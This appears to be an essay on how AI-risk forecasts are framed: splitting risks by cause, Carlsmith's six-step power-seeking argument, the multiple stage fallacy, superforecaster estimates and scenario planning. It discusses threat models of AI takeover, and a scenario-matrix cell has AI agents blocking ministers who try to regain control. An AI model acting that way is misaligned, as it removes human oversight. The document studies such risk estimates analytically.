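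Naming a believable route to an AI outcome should raise readers' estimates if they had overlooked that route, and change them little if they had already considered it. Naming an odd route could lower their estimates. Readers might rate "AI control through the purchase of every lithium mine, or by any other route" as less likely than plain "AI control", even though both descriptions cover the same outcomes.

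### Giving each route its own probability

Slovic and colleagues imagined an engineer trying to reassure an audience about nuclear waste buried in salt. The engineer lists the ways the waste could escape and explains how improbable each one is, but the audience leaves alarmed at how many things could go wrong. They thought the availability heuristic would probably cause this reaction, but did not test it. More recent experiments suggest that giving exact figures for each route could have the opposite effect.

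Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, recruited 390 people online for their first experiment and analysed the answers of the 376 who passed an attention check. Everyone read that each person in the world had a 58% chance of catching a new bacterial infection from a flea bite. The researchers then varied what came next:

- One group read that the 58% came from a single type of flea.
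- A second group read the names of seven types of flea that could transmit the infection, without probabilities.
- A third group read the same seven names with a probability beside each, such as 8%, and the seven figures added up to 58%.

People then rated how likely the infection was by moving an unnumbered slider between "not likely at all" and "extremely likely", which was recorded as a score from 0 to 100. The researchers later repeated the design with 601 people and a medicine that had a 58% chance of causing a headache by acting on any of nine proteins.

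| What people saw | Infection from fleas | Headache from a medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Total only | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Total and list of causes | 61.1 | 65.8 |
| Total, list of causes and a probability for each | 47.9 | 53.9 |

Naming the causes raised the ratings, as Tversky and Koehler would predict. Adding a probability for each cause lowered the ratings below those of people who saw only the total probability. Karmarkar and Kupor call this drop the *unlikelihood effect*.

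Everyone had just read that the risk was 58%, and the slider measured how likely that felt, so a position of 48 does not mean that someone believed the risk was 48%. The experiment therefore cannot show which group was most accurate. But all three groups saw the same total, so the list and its figures must have produced the differences between them.

Another experiment makes the lower ratings harder to defend. Some people read that a medicine causes headaches in 70% of users by acting on a protein. Others read that it causes them in 70.001%, 70% through one protein and 0.001% through another. The slightly larger risk received the lower rating, 6.9 against 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers gave other people only the totals, 70% and 70.001% received about the same rating, so listing the second protein must have lowered the rating.

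Karmarkar and Kupor also ruled out some simpler explanations. The effect remained in several experiments where participants had to confirm that only one protein could act in any one person. It therefore did not come from people thinking that all the causes had to occur together, which would make the probabilities multiply as they do for the steps of a single story. Wishful thinking does not explain the effect either, since ratings also fell when turmeric had a 70% chance of boosting the immune system instead of harming it. The effect also occurred with a large probability, as dividing an 86% risk into 46% and 40% lowered the average rating from 77 to 70.

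Karmarkar and Kupor think that people who see a list without figures add up reasons, while people who see figures do something closer to averaging their impressions. People can't be literally averaging the figures, because the seven flea probabilities average about 8%, far below the ratings people gave. In the headache experiment, people wrote down their thoughts and labelled each as a reason why the headache was likely, a reason why it was unlikely, or neither. The share of "unlikely" thoughts was 16% among people who saw figures and 10% among those who saw only the total. This is modest evidence for the explanation, and Karmarkar and Kupor concede that the labels may have hinted at what they were looking for.

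The effect can extend to decisions. In one experiment, 511 people learned of the same 74% infection risk and could order up to ten grams of a protective spice at a dollar a gram. Those who saw the risk divided among nine fleas ordered about 0.7 grams less on average than those who saw it attributed to one flea.

### The same AI forecast with and without figures

These results suggest that a tree without numbers and a tree with numbers can push readers' estimates in opposite directions. The table applies the flea and headache results to three possible versions of the running example, all stating that AI control by the end of 2035 has an 8% chance. Its entries are predictions rather than findings about AI.

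| Version of the forecast | Predicted effect on how likely the outcome feels |
|---|---|
| "8%" | Starting point for comparison |
| "8%, through a handover, a coup, a slow drift or some other route" | Higher |
| "8%: handover 3%, coup 2%, slow drift 1%, all other ways 2%" | Lower |

The prediction could fail because the AI tree differs from Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments in several ways. Most of their totals were well above 50%. A supplementary experiment found the effect with a total below 50%, but 8% may feel so unlikely that dividing it changes little. Their lists were also complete and their causes equally unfamiliar, while the AI tree has a catch-all branch and some readers know its routes well. A reader who thinks of AI control as a robot war might find a slow drift of office decisions an odd example, and the version without figures could then lower the rating, as mentioning horses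 did for Sarah's pets.

A reader who fills in the figures on a blank tree has a different task, and the physicians' answers are the better guide to it. Someone who would say 8% when asked directly about AI control might give the four branches 4%, 3%, 2% and 3%, a total of 12%. Cutting each branch by a third would bring the total back to 8%, but if the branches reminded the reader of a route they had overlooked, the reader should raise the direct answer instead.

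Karmarkar and Kupor advise health officials to emphasise the total, instead of listing every cause with its probability, when they want to convey that a risk is highly probable. They note that this conflicts with full transparency. An author who followed that advice for AI would print only the 8%, and readers could not tell how much of it depends on the handover, or how little would remain if governments kept control of their own budgets and power grids.

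## What happens when an argument is split into steps and multiplied

An author who prints only a total also hides the steps behind it. The 3% for the handover story comes from multiplying the probabilities of three steps, and an author can publish that calculation instead of the story. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) did so for the claim that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

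### Six steps to 5%

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. These AI systems beat the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have happened.

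| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Probability in 2021 | Chance of every step so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
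| Damage | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the six steps. He warned readers not to rely on the figure. With low and high values for each step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

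Modest changes at every step produce a large change in the product. Raising each probability by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 75% × 90% × 50% × 75% × 50% × 100%, or about 13%. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives less than 2%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the steps. A ten-point rise at every step would explain the change, but so would a rise in alignment difficulty alone from 40% to 80%, so readers cannot tell which steps he revised. Both totals are one researcher's estimates from before the release of ChatGPT, and quoting either as a current forecast would be misleading.

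### The multiple stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky criticized this way of arguing as the *multiple stage fallacy*, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a small number. His example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% for all six. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%.

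The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence of an error in Silver's 2015 estimate than Trump's victory is. Unlikely things happen, so Trump could have won even if 2% was a good estimate. Yudkowsky thinks Silver judged the late stages by picturing Trump as he was in August 2015, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won the early stages.

A reader who made the same mistake with the handover story, judging the last step without assuming the earlier ones, might put that step at 4% instead of 20%. Their estimate for the whole story would then drop from 3% to 0.6%.

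Even people who know that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded find this hard to do. The blogger Jeff Kaufman multiplied about 30 probabilities to estimate whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, something surprising must have happened, perhaps a boom in the popularity of cryonics, which would make the later steps more likely too. Few people would revise 30 estimates to account for that.

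Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. If six steps should each get 95%, the total is 74%, but a cautious reader who gives each step 85% gets 38%. A sceptic can also lower almost any estimate by adding steps, even trivial ones. A commenter on Carlsmith's work noted that ten steps such as "the universe has not ended by then", at a cautious 99% each, would take about 10% off the total.

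The last complaint is that some of the listed steps may not be necessary. People then report the probability of the story as the probability of the outcome. In the running example, they would report 3% for AI control instead of 8%.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article, adds that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find arguments that multiply the probabilities of many steps more persuasive. Yudkowsky's advice to lower an estimate at every "and" applies to the probability of the whole story, and a reader who uses the lowered estimate as the probability of the outcome is mistaken.

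Kaufman replied that he had estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. He wanted more examples of the method going wrong before anyone called it a fallacy. Another commenter recalled that the best entrants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Both have a point about the word "fallacy", because multiplying steps is valid if a reader avoids the three mistakes, though Yudkowsky argues that hardly anybody does.

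### What Carlsmith says in reply

Carlsmith raised all three problems in his report and conceded that the product is a lower bound. A company might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second step assumes, or a system might seek power without having all three APS abilities. He still thought the six steps captured his main doubts, and said he would worry much less, at least for the next half-century, if one of them proved false.

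He also argued that short arguments can mislead, because someone who forecasts the catastrophe directly, or in two broad steps, may overlook how many separate things it requires. Evidence that people make errors when they multiply does not show that they make fewer when they guess the overall probability, and some outcomes do need many things to happen.

To test whether the number of steps had driven his answer, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a catastrophic loss of human power, which multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six-step version. This is a weak test, as he admitted, because he had long been thinking in terms of the six steps. The shorter version should also have come out higher, not lower, because it no longer requires strong incentives and so covers more routes to catastrophe. The difference is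 far too small to matter beside a range of 1% to 40%, but it does suggest that he was fitting new numbers to an old total.

The choice of what to multiply may matter more than the number of steps. In Carlsmith's version, humanity escapes if any one of the six steps fails. An author could instead multiply the steps needed for safety. Suppose researchers must learn to make AI safe, every company must use what they learn, governments must stop those that refuse, and the safeguards must last for decades. Someone who cautiously gives each of these 80% gets a 41% chance of safety and a 59% chance of disaster. Cautious estimates lower the probability of whichever outcome requires every step, which is catastrophe in Carlsmith's version and safety in this one.

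According to *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* (2023), people who discussed a model built on Carlsmith's steps thought it leaned towards optimism for this reason. They advised against simply switching to the opposite structure, which would lean towards pessimism. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of a similar error in arguments that list alternative routes to an outcome. Six independent routes with a 2% chance each give a combined chance of about 11%. If a reader rounds each up to 10%, the combined chance becomes 47%.

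### Does splitting a judgement make it more accurate?

Psychologists have tested the method on questions with known answers. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon. Some estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated several simpler quantities, such as the US population, which a formula then combined. The table gives the typical error as a ratio, so 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true figure.

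| Quantity | True figure | Error of direct estimates | Error of estimates in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
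| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or more, often greatly, but hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting only when people are very unsure of a quantity, its value is extreme, and they can judge the parts better than the whole. For Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so multiplying only compounded the errors.

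The product is furthest off when the errors all point the same way. Two parts that are each 20% too high give a product 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, finds multiplication especially sensitive to correlated errors. Carlsmith's steps seem vulnerable to them, because somebody who is too relaxed about AI will probably set most of the figures too low. If all six were 20% too low, the product would be about a quarter of what it should be.

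Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for a range of values for each of several almanac quantities, either directly or by splitting the quantity into parts. Some people received the parts from the experimenters and others chose their own. Neither method of splitting significantly improved the accuracy of the middle estimates or the reliability of the ranges. Splitting did change the direction of the error, so that people who had tended to guess too low now tended to guess too high. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so steps that feel manageable don't guarantee a better answer.

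Almanac quantities are a poor match for the chance of a single event. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) is closer because it asked graduate business students for probabilities, on 32 general knowledge questions. Some answered directly, while others gave conditional probabilities based on a related event, which the researchers combined. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students answered again.

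This supports splitting, though perhaps not the kind Carlsmith used. The usual way to combine such answers is a weighted average,

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B).

An average over the cases where B happens and where it doesn't includes every route to A, and random errors in its parts tend to cancel. According to the study's abstract, the method reduces random errors and overly extreme answers. A product of six steps can become extreme, and it leaves out every future in which one of the steps fails. None of these experiments concerned events decades away, so they cannot show whether six steps or a direct guess gives the better estimate of AI risk.

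### Direct and step-by-step estimates of AI risk

Some of the people who assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's steps also had an overall estimate in mind. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a collection Carlsmith published, the researcher Ben Garfinkel reports that his probabilities multiplied to 0.4%, when he would have expected a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased the result downwards, even if the argument needs that many. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, also reviewed the report, and says his real estimate was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his probabilities because of the multiple stage fallacy.

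The largest comparison comes from 21 superforecasters whom the company Good Judgment recruited to review the report, as Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and gave final figures in May 2023. Multiplying their median answers for the six steps gives about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%.

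That gap could arise even if every forecaster multiplied correctly, so it doesn't by itself show the fallacy. Suppose three people judge an argument with two steps. One gives the steps 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

Good Judgment also warned the superforecasters that people might estimate conditional probabilities badly or avoid extreme numbers, then asked whether the product of their step estimates differed from the total they would have given directly. This was a sensible question, but they had already worked through the steps, and Good Judgment had suggested which direction the error would take. A better test would randomly assign some forecasters to estimate the steps and others to estimate only the total.

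In the three cases with both figures, the product was lower than the overall estimate. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction but does not show which figure to trust more. Garfinkel's overall estimate of a couple of percent may have been a sound judgement distorted by splitting the argument into steps, or a hunch that closer examination showed to be wrong.

The steps did not lead the reviewers to agree either. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned his own probabilities to the steps without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. The philosopher David Thorstad got 0.00002%. Nate Soares, whose *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* call 5% much too low, put the risk above 77%.

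Multiplication exaggerates how far apart people like Thorstad and Soares are at any one step. Six steps of about 8% each would give Thorstad's total, and six of about 96% would give Soares's, so a 12-fold difference at each step becomes a nearly four-million-fold difference in the total.

### Asking what would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried another way of splitting the question. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named earlier events that they thought were at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their estimate.

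One such event resembles the opening of the handover story. It would occur if, by 2030, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, kept at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or restricted people's movement, housing or internet access on a similar scale. Suppose the imaginary reader thinks this 10% likely, and would put AI control by 2035 at 35% if it happened and at 5% if it didn't. The two answers must average back to the reader's present figure:

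0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 5% = 8%.

If the probabilities were inconsistent, the reader would have found a contradiction to fix. The reader can also see from the tree what to watch for, whereas the 3% for the whole story doesn't show how to revise it when news arrives.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of extinction risk. A question scored well if its event was reasonably likely and likely to change minds. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 outscored all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times more informative (p = 0.025).

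"Informative" here means that the forecasters expected the answer to change their forecasts, which may not make them more accurate. If Yudkowsky is right that people underestimate how much a surprise would change their minds, these scores are inaccurate too. The first real check will come in 2030, when the outcomes of some of the events will be known.

### Where two readers part

Despite its faults, a list of steps with probabilities lets people who disagree about the total see which steps they disagree on. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of the superforecasters.

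| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty, and gave the three together a chance of 42% against his 21%. But they thought it much less likely that AI would then do a trillion dollars of damage, and eight times less likely that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. A reader who saw only the totals might instead guess that the superforecasters doubted the technology or thought it easy to control.

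They also disagreed about whether that loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics, so discoveries about AI are unlikely to resolve it. If the superforecasters adopted his 95% estimate for this step, the product of their estimates would rise only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about how well people would contain a dangerous system, which evidence could inform.

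Readers can compare their estimates for a step only if they understand it in the same way. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. The superforecasters as a group put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 80% and the chance of artificial general intelligence by then at 40%, though Carlsmith doubts that the definitions differ enough to explain the gap.

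Splitting an argument into steps makes it easier to apply a published objection. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the idea that AI agents will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea, and that its leading defenders have not established one. A reader who agrees should lower their probabilities for alignment difficulty and damage, but can leave those for feasibility and incentives unchanged.

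Two people who finish *AI 2027* and find its ending far-fetched have no such list to compare. One may doubt that AI would turn against people, while the other expects that but doubts it could win. The superforecasters' answers also suggest that a story for sceptical readers should explain in detail how machines could defeat people, which Kaveh complained that extinction scenarios tend to cover too quickly.

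## What scenario planners found when they tested their methods

Scenario planners, who help companies and governments prepare for change, usually write several stories and put a probability on none of them, whereas Carlsmith put a probability on every step of one argument. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) describes scenarios as by far the most widely shared tool in futures research, although scholars still disagree about what the word means. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios and reports that researchers have tested few of them. The existing tests bear on AI scenarios because planners have long claimed that stories without numbers make people consider a wider range of futures.

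### Four stories from one matrix

The standard method in many fields is *intuitive logics*. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, describe it in eight stages. Suppose a team of officials used it to think about AI control:

1. The team chooses a question, here whether governments will still control AI systems at the end of 2035.
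2. The team lists *driving forces*, the things that could affect the answer, such as rivalry between states, the price of AI agents and the skill of safety testers.
3. The team groups related forces into clusters and draws arrows from causes to effects, so that each cluster leads to one outcome. Rivalry and cheap agents might both affect how much work governments hand over.
4. For each cluster, the team describes the two most extreme outcomes that it still finds plausible. Governments might hand over almost nothing or nearly everything.
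5. The team ranks the clusters by how uncertain their outcomes are and how much they matter, and keeps the top two.
6. The team crosses those two clusters to make a matrix with four boxes.
7. The team notes what the world would be like in each box.
8. The team turns each set of notes into a story that explains how that world came about.

| | Testers notice unintended goals | Testers miss unintended goals |
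|---|---|---|
| **Governments hand over almost nothing** | AI agents give advice, and developers correct the faulty ones | Faulty agents give bad advice, but ministers can switch them off |
| **Governments hand over nearly everything** | Agents run budgets and power grids as ministers intended | Agents block the ministers who try to take back control |

The handover story belongs in the bottom right-hand box. The team gives no box a probability, though the matrix looks a little like a probability tree. The boxes also leave out most futures because the team chose extremes. If each extreme had a 10% chance and the two clusters were independent, each box would have a 1% chance, and all four together 4%. The other 96% of futures would lie somewhere in between. A reader who took the four stories for a complete list might wrongly give each a 25% chance.

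### Why planners leave out the numbers

Planners want to change how people picture the world around them. Derbyshire and colleagues describe managers whose past success leads them to expect more of the same, so they keep an old strategy after conditions have changed. Planners hope that showing managers several contrasting futures will break this habit.

In the 2023 paper, Derbyshire and colleagues also defend leaving probabilities out of scenarios. They argue that people can properly assign probabilities only when they can list every possibility, as with a roll of the dice, and that markets and governments keep producing possibilities nobody had listed. They accept that this is a matter of degree, and that forecasting works better over short periods, when fewer things can happen.

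In their 2025 paper, Derbyshire and colleagues argue that a risk assessor should turn as many unknown possibilities as possible into named ones, even when a probability tree has a catch-all branch for them, because people who admit that unknown possibilities exist can still be surprised by them. The students and mechanics who put too little probability on the catch-all branch of a car fault tree lend this some support. But someone who has named more routes still needs a probability for those left unnamed.

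Scenario planners ask whether a scenario is plausible rather than probable. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues distinguish the two and call plausibility a central quality criterion for scenarios. Supporters of this approach reason that plausible futures include all the probable ones and some improbable ones, so a search for plausible futures should find more than a search for probable ones.

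In 2008 two researchers who study energy and climate policy argued that detailed storylines often narrow people's sense of what could happen. Past projections of energy demand and carbon dioxide emissions had been overconfident, and analysts had often relied on storylines without probabilities to show the uncertainty. The researchers argued that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to think of other ways to reach the same outcome. If so, planners could finish a scenario exercise with a few vivid futures in mind and a poorer sense of the other possibilities.

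Experiments support both parts of this charge. The forecasters in Istanbul gave higher estimates for a diplomatic break when the question included an invasion of Poland, and support theory explains why people give too little weight to unnamed routes to an outcome. But the critics were applying research on judgement to scenario planning, and nobody had yet tested whether their charge held for planners.

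Planners usually answer that scenarios are not forecasts. *'Plausible' energy scenarios* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) describes exploratory scenarios as plausible pathways that highlight uncertainty, rather than as the most probable developments. That explains what scenario writers mean, but the handover story could still raise a reader's probability estimate from 8% to 15%, even if it states no probability.

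### Does "plausible" mean anything different from "probable"?

Schmidt-Scheele proposes that a scenario's plausibility depends on how its author tells the story, how its parts fit together, how much users trust its sources and methods, and what users already believe. The proposal covers people who had no part in writing the scenario, like almost all readers of published AI scenarios. In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020), a book from the same year, Schmidt-Scheele tests hypotheses about plausibility in an experiment and explains how users' assessments vary across scenario methods.

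The way planners build and present a scenario can affect how plausible it seems. Whether it also affects how probable the scenario seems depends partly on whether people distinguish "plausible" from "probable".

Derbyshire and colleagues (2025) tested this on 264 people with university degrees, recruited online during the coronavirus pandemic. The participants went through the fourth stage of intuitive logics, where a team chooses its extremes. They all judged both the number of Covid-19 deaths in England in February 2022 and the median UK house price in August 2022.

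For each topic, participants saw the figure for August 2021, which was 2,989 deaths for one and £264,244 for the other. They studied a diagram of driving forces, then one version that led to a high outcome and another that led to a low one. The diagrams came in a simple and a complex form. Participants then gave a high value and a low value, which had to be "probable" for some, "plausible" for others and "surprising" for the rest. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

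| Word in the question | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |

For house prices, "surprising" produced a range about twice as wide as "plausible" did. "Plausible" produced a somewhat wider range than "probable", but that difference came entirely from people who saw the simple diagram, and it was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test.

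The evidence on deaths is weaker. Answers varied so much that a few enormous figures must have pulled up the average of 39,935. Among people who saw the complex diagram, those who gave plausible values had a slightly wider range than those who gave surprising ones. Derbyshire and colleagues found no significant difference between "plausible" and "probable" on this topic.

The participants also rated how well 11 statements described the word they had been given. People in the "plausible" group tended to give similar ratings to "follows from an understandable and compelling story" and "there is nothing that might block or prevent it happening". They rated "likely to happen" and "there is strong evidence that it will happen" separately from these. They seem to have distinguished a good story from a likely event, yet the numbers they gave for "plausible" were much like those other participants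 gave for "probable". Calling an AI scenario "plausible, not probable" therefore probably won't stop readers from treating it as a forecast.

The experiment also doesn't show that the word "surprising" improves anyone's judgement. Someone asked to name a surprising house price should name one they think unlikely, so a wide range may show only that they followed the instruction. Derbyshire and colleagues measured how wide the ranges were but didn't check whether the eventual figures fell inside them. Experiments by Schoemaker in 1993 and by Kuhn and Sniezek in 1996 came closer to measuring belief. They asked people for a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value, both before and after a scenario exercise.

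The 2025 participants also worked alone, for about 20 minutes. A real exercise can last several days, and team members can challenge one another's extremes.

### Branches that made good forecasters worse

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts about politics and economics and comparing them with what happened. Experts who drew on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas, whom he called "foxes", were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

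*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, also describes scenario exercises that Tetlock gave some of the experts. In one, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, they judged whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic question added up to 100%. They then judged a longer list of possible futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. Their probabilities for this list added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' added up to 209%.

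Such exercises often end with participants adjusting their probabilities to add up to 100%. When the foxes did this, they tended not to return to their original answers, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. Suppose, for example, that a fox starts by giving Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. After working through the list of scenarios, the fox gives a total of 90% to those in which Canada breaks up and 119% to those in which it doesn't. Dividing both totals by 2.09 makes them add up to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 43%, more than double the original estimate.

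Most experiments on format can show only that estimates changed. Tetlock could also compare the forecasts with what happened, and he found that the foxes' estimates had become less accurate. The hedgehogs, whom planners would most like to make more open-minded, gained little from the exercise.

The result depends on which events happened. Canada stayed together, and an exercise that draws attention to dramatic change will look bad whenever little changes. Collins reports that simple rules that extended the recent past beat the experts on Tetlock's questions, so little change was common in them. The same exercise might have improved forecasts made just before an upheaval. Nobody knows whether AI will bring little change or an upheaval, but the foxes' total of 209% suggests that readers who can see the case for many different futures may be the most likely to overestimate how likely each one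 is.

### Scenario training and probability training

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which tested scenario thinking as a skill that forecasters could learn. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to a 45-minute course on scenarios, a 45-minute course on probability, or neither, for a year of forecasting that began in September 2011.

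The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability course taught them to check how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence.

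The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 2012. Mellers and colleagues scored them with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens, because (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02, and 1.62 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

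Over the year, people with probability training were more accurate than people with scenario training, who were more accurate than people with neither. The table shows average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, middle two weeks | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, middle two weeks | In a team, last week |
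|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

In the first week, scenario training helped almost as much as probability training. By the middle of the time a question was open, scenario training no longer helped, but probability training still did. Thinking of more possibilities may help most before the news has ruled any of them out, though the differences in the table are too small to be sure of the pattern.

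This result is more favorable to scenarios than Tetlock's exercise was, but the two studies tested different things. The Good Judgment forecasters gave a probability for every question, and their course had warned them about the error that the foxes made. The warnings may have helped more than imagining futures did. The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, and planners argue that scenarios are most useful over much longer periods.

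Mellers and colleagues describe a forecasting question that shows what planners worry about. The question, which opened in September 2011, was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the past rate of such clashes, and lowered their forecasts over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 (lower is better), about the same as a constant forecast of 15%, and untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31. The low forecasts may still have been reasonable, but someone preparing for such a clash would have needed to know more than that it was unlikely.

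### Keeping the story and the estimate apart

In Tetlock's exercise, the same people explored the branches and estimated their probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting these tasks between two groups for AI. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would then independently estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do.

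The idea comes from the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries radioactive caesium across the north-east of the city. The insurers estimate only their losses, but Carpenter and colleagues would have them estimate the attack's probability too.

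In each round of their proposed process, the writers produce a story, and the underwriters estimate its probability over a set period and the loss if it happens. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have already happened. The organizer then combines all these figures, publishes them with the story, and orders another.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new story moves a catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one. The stories are meant to counter what Nassim Taleb calls the *Lucretius problem*, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

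The model measures what a risk analyst loses by skipping this work. For each type of catastrophe, the expected loss per year is

λ × ξ,

where λ (lambda) is the average number of times it happens in a year and ξ (xi) is the average damage each time. Analysts who do not speculate systematically will still think of some catastrophes by chance. If they notice a given imagined catastrophe with probability π, they will on average underestimate the expected loss from it by

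(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

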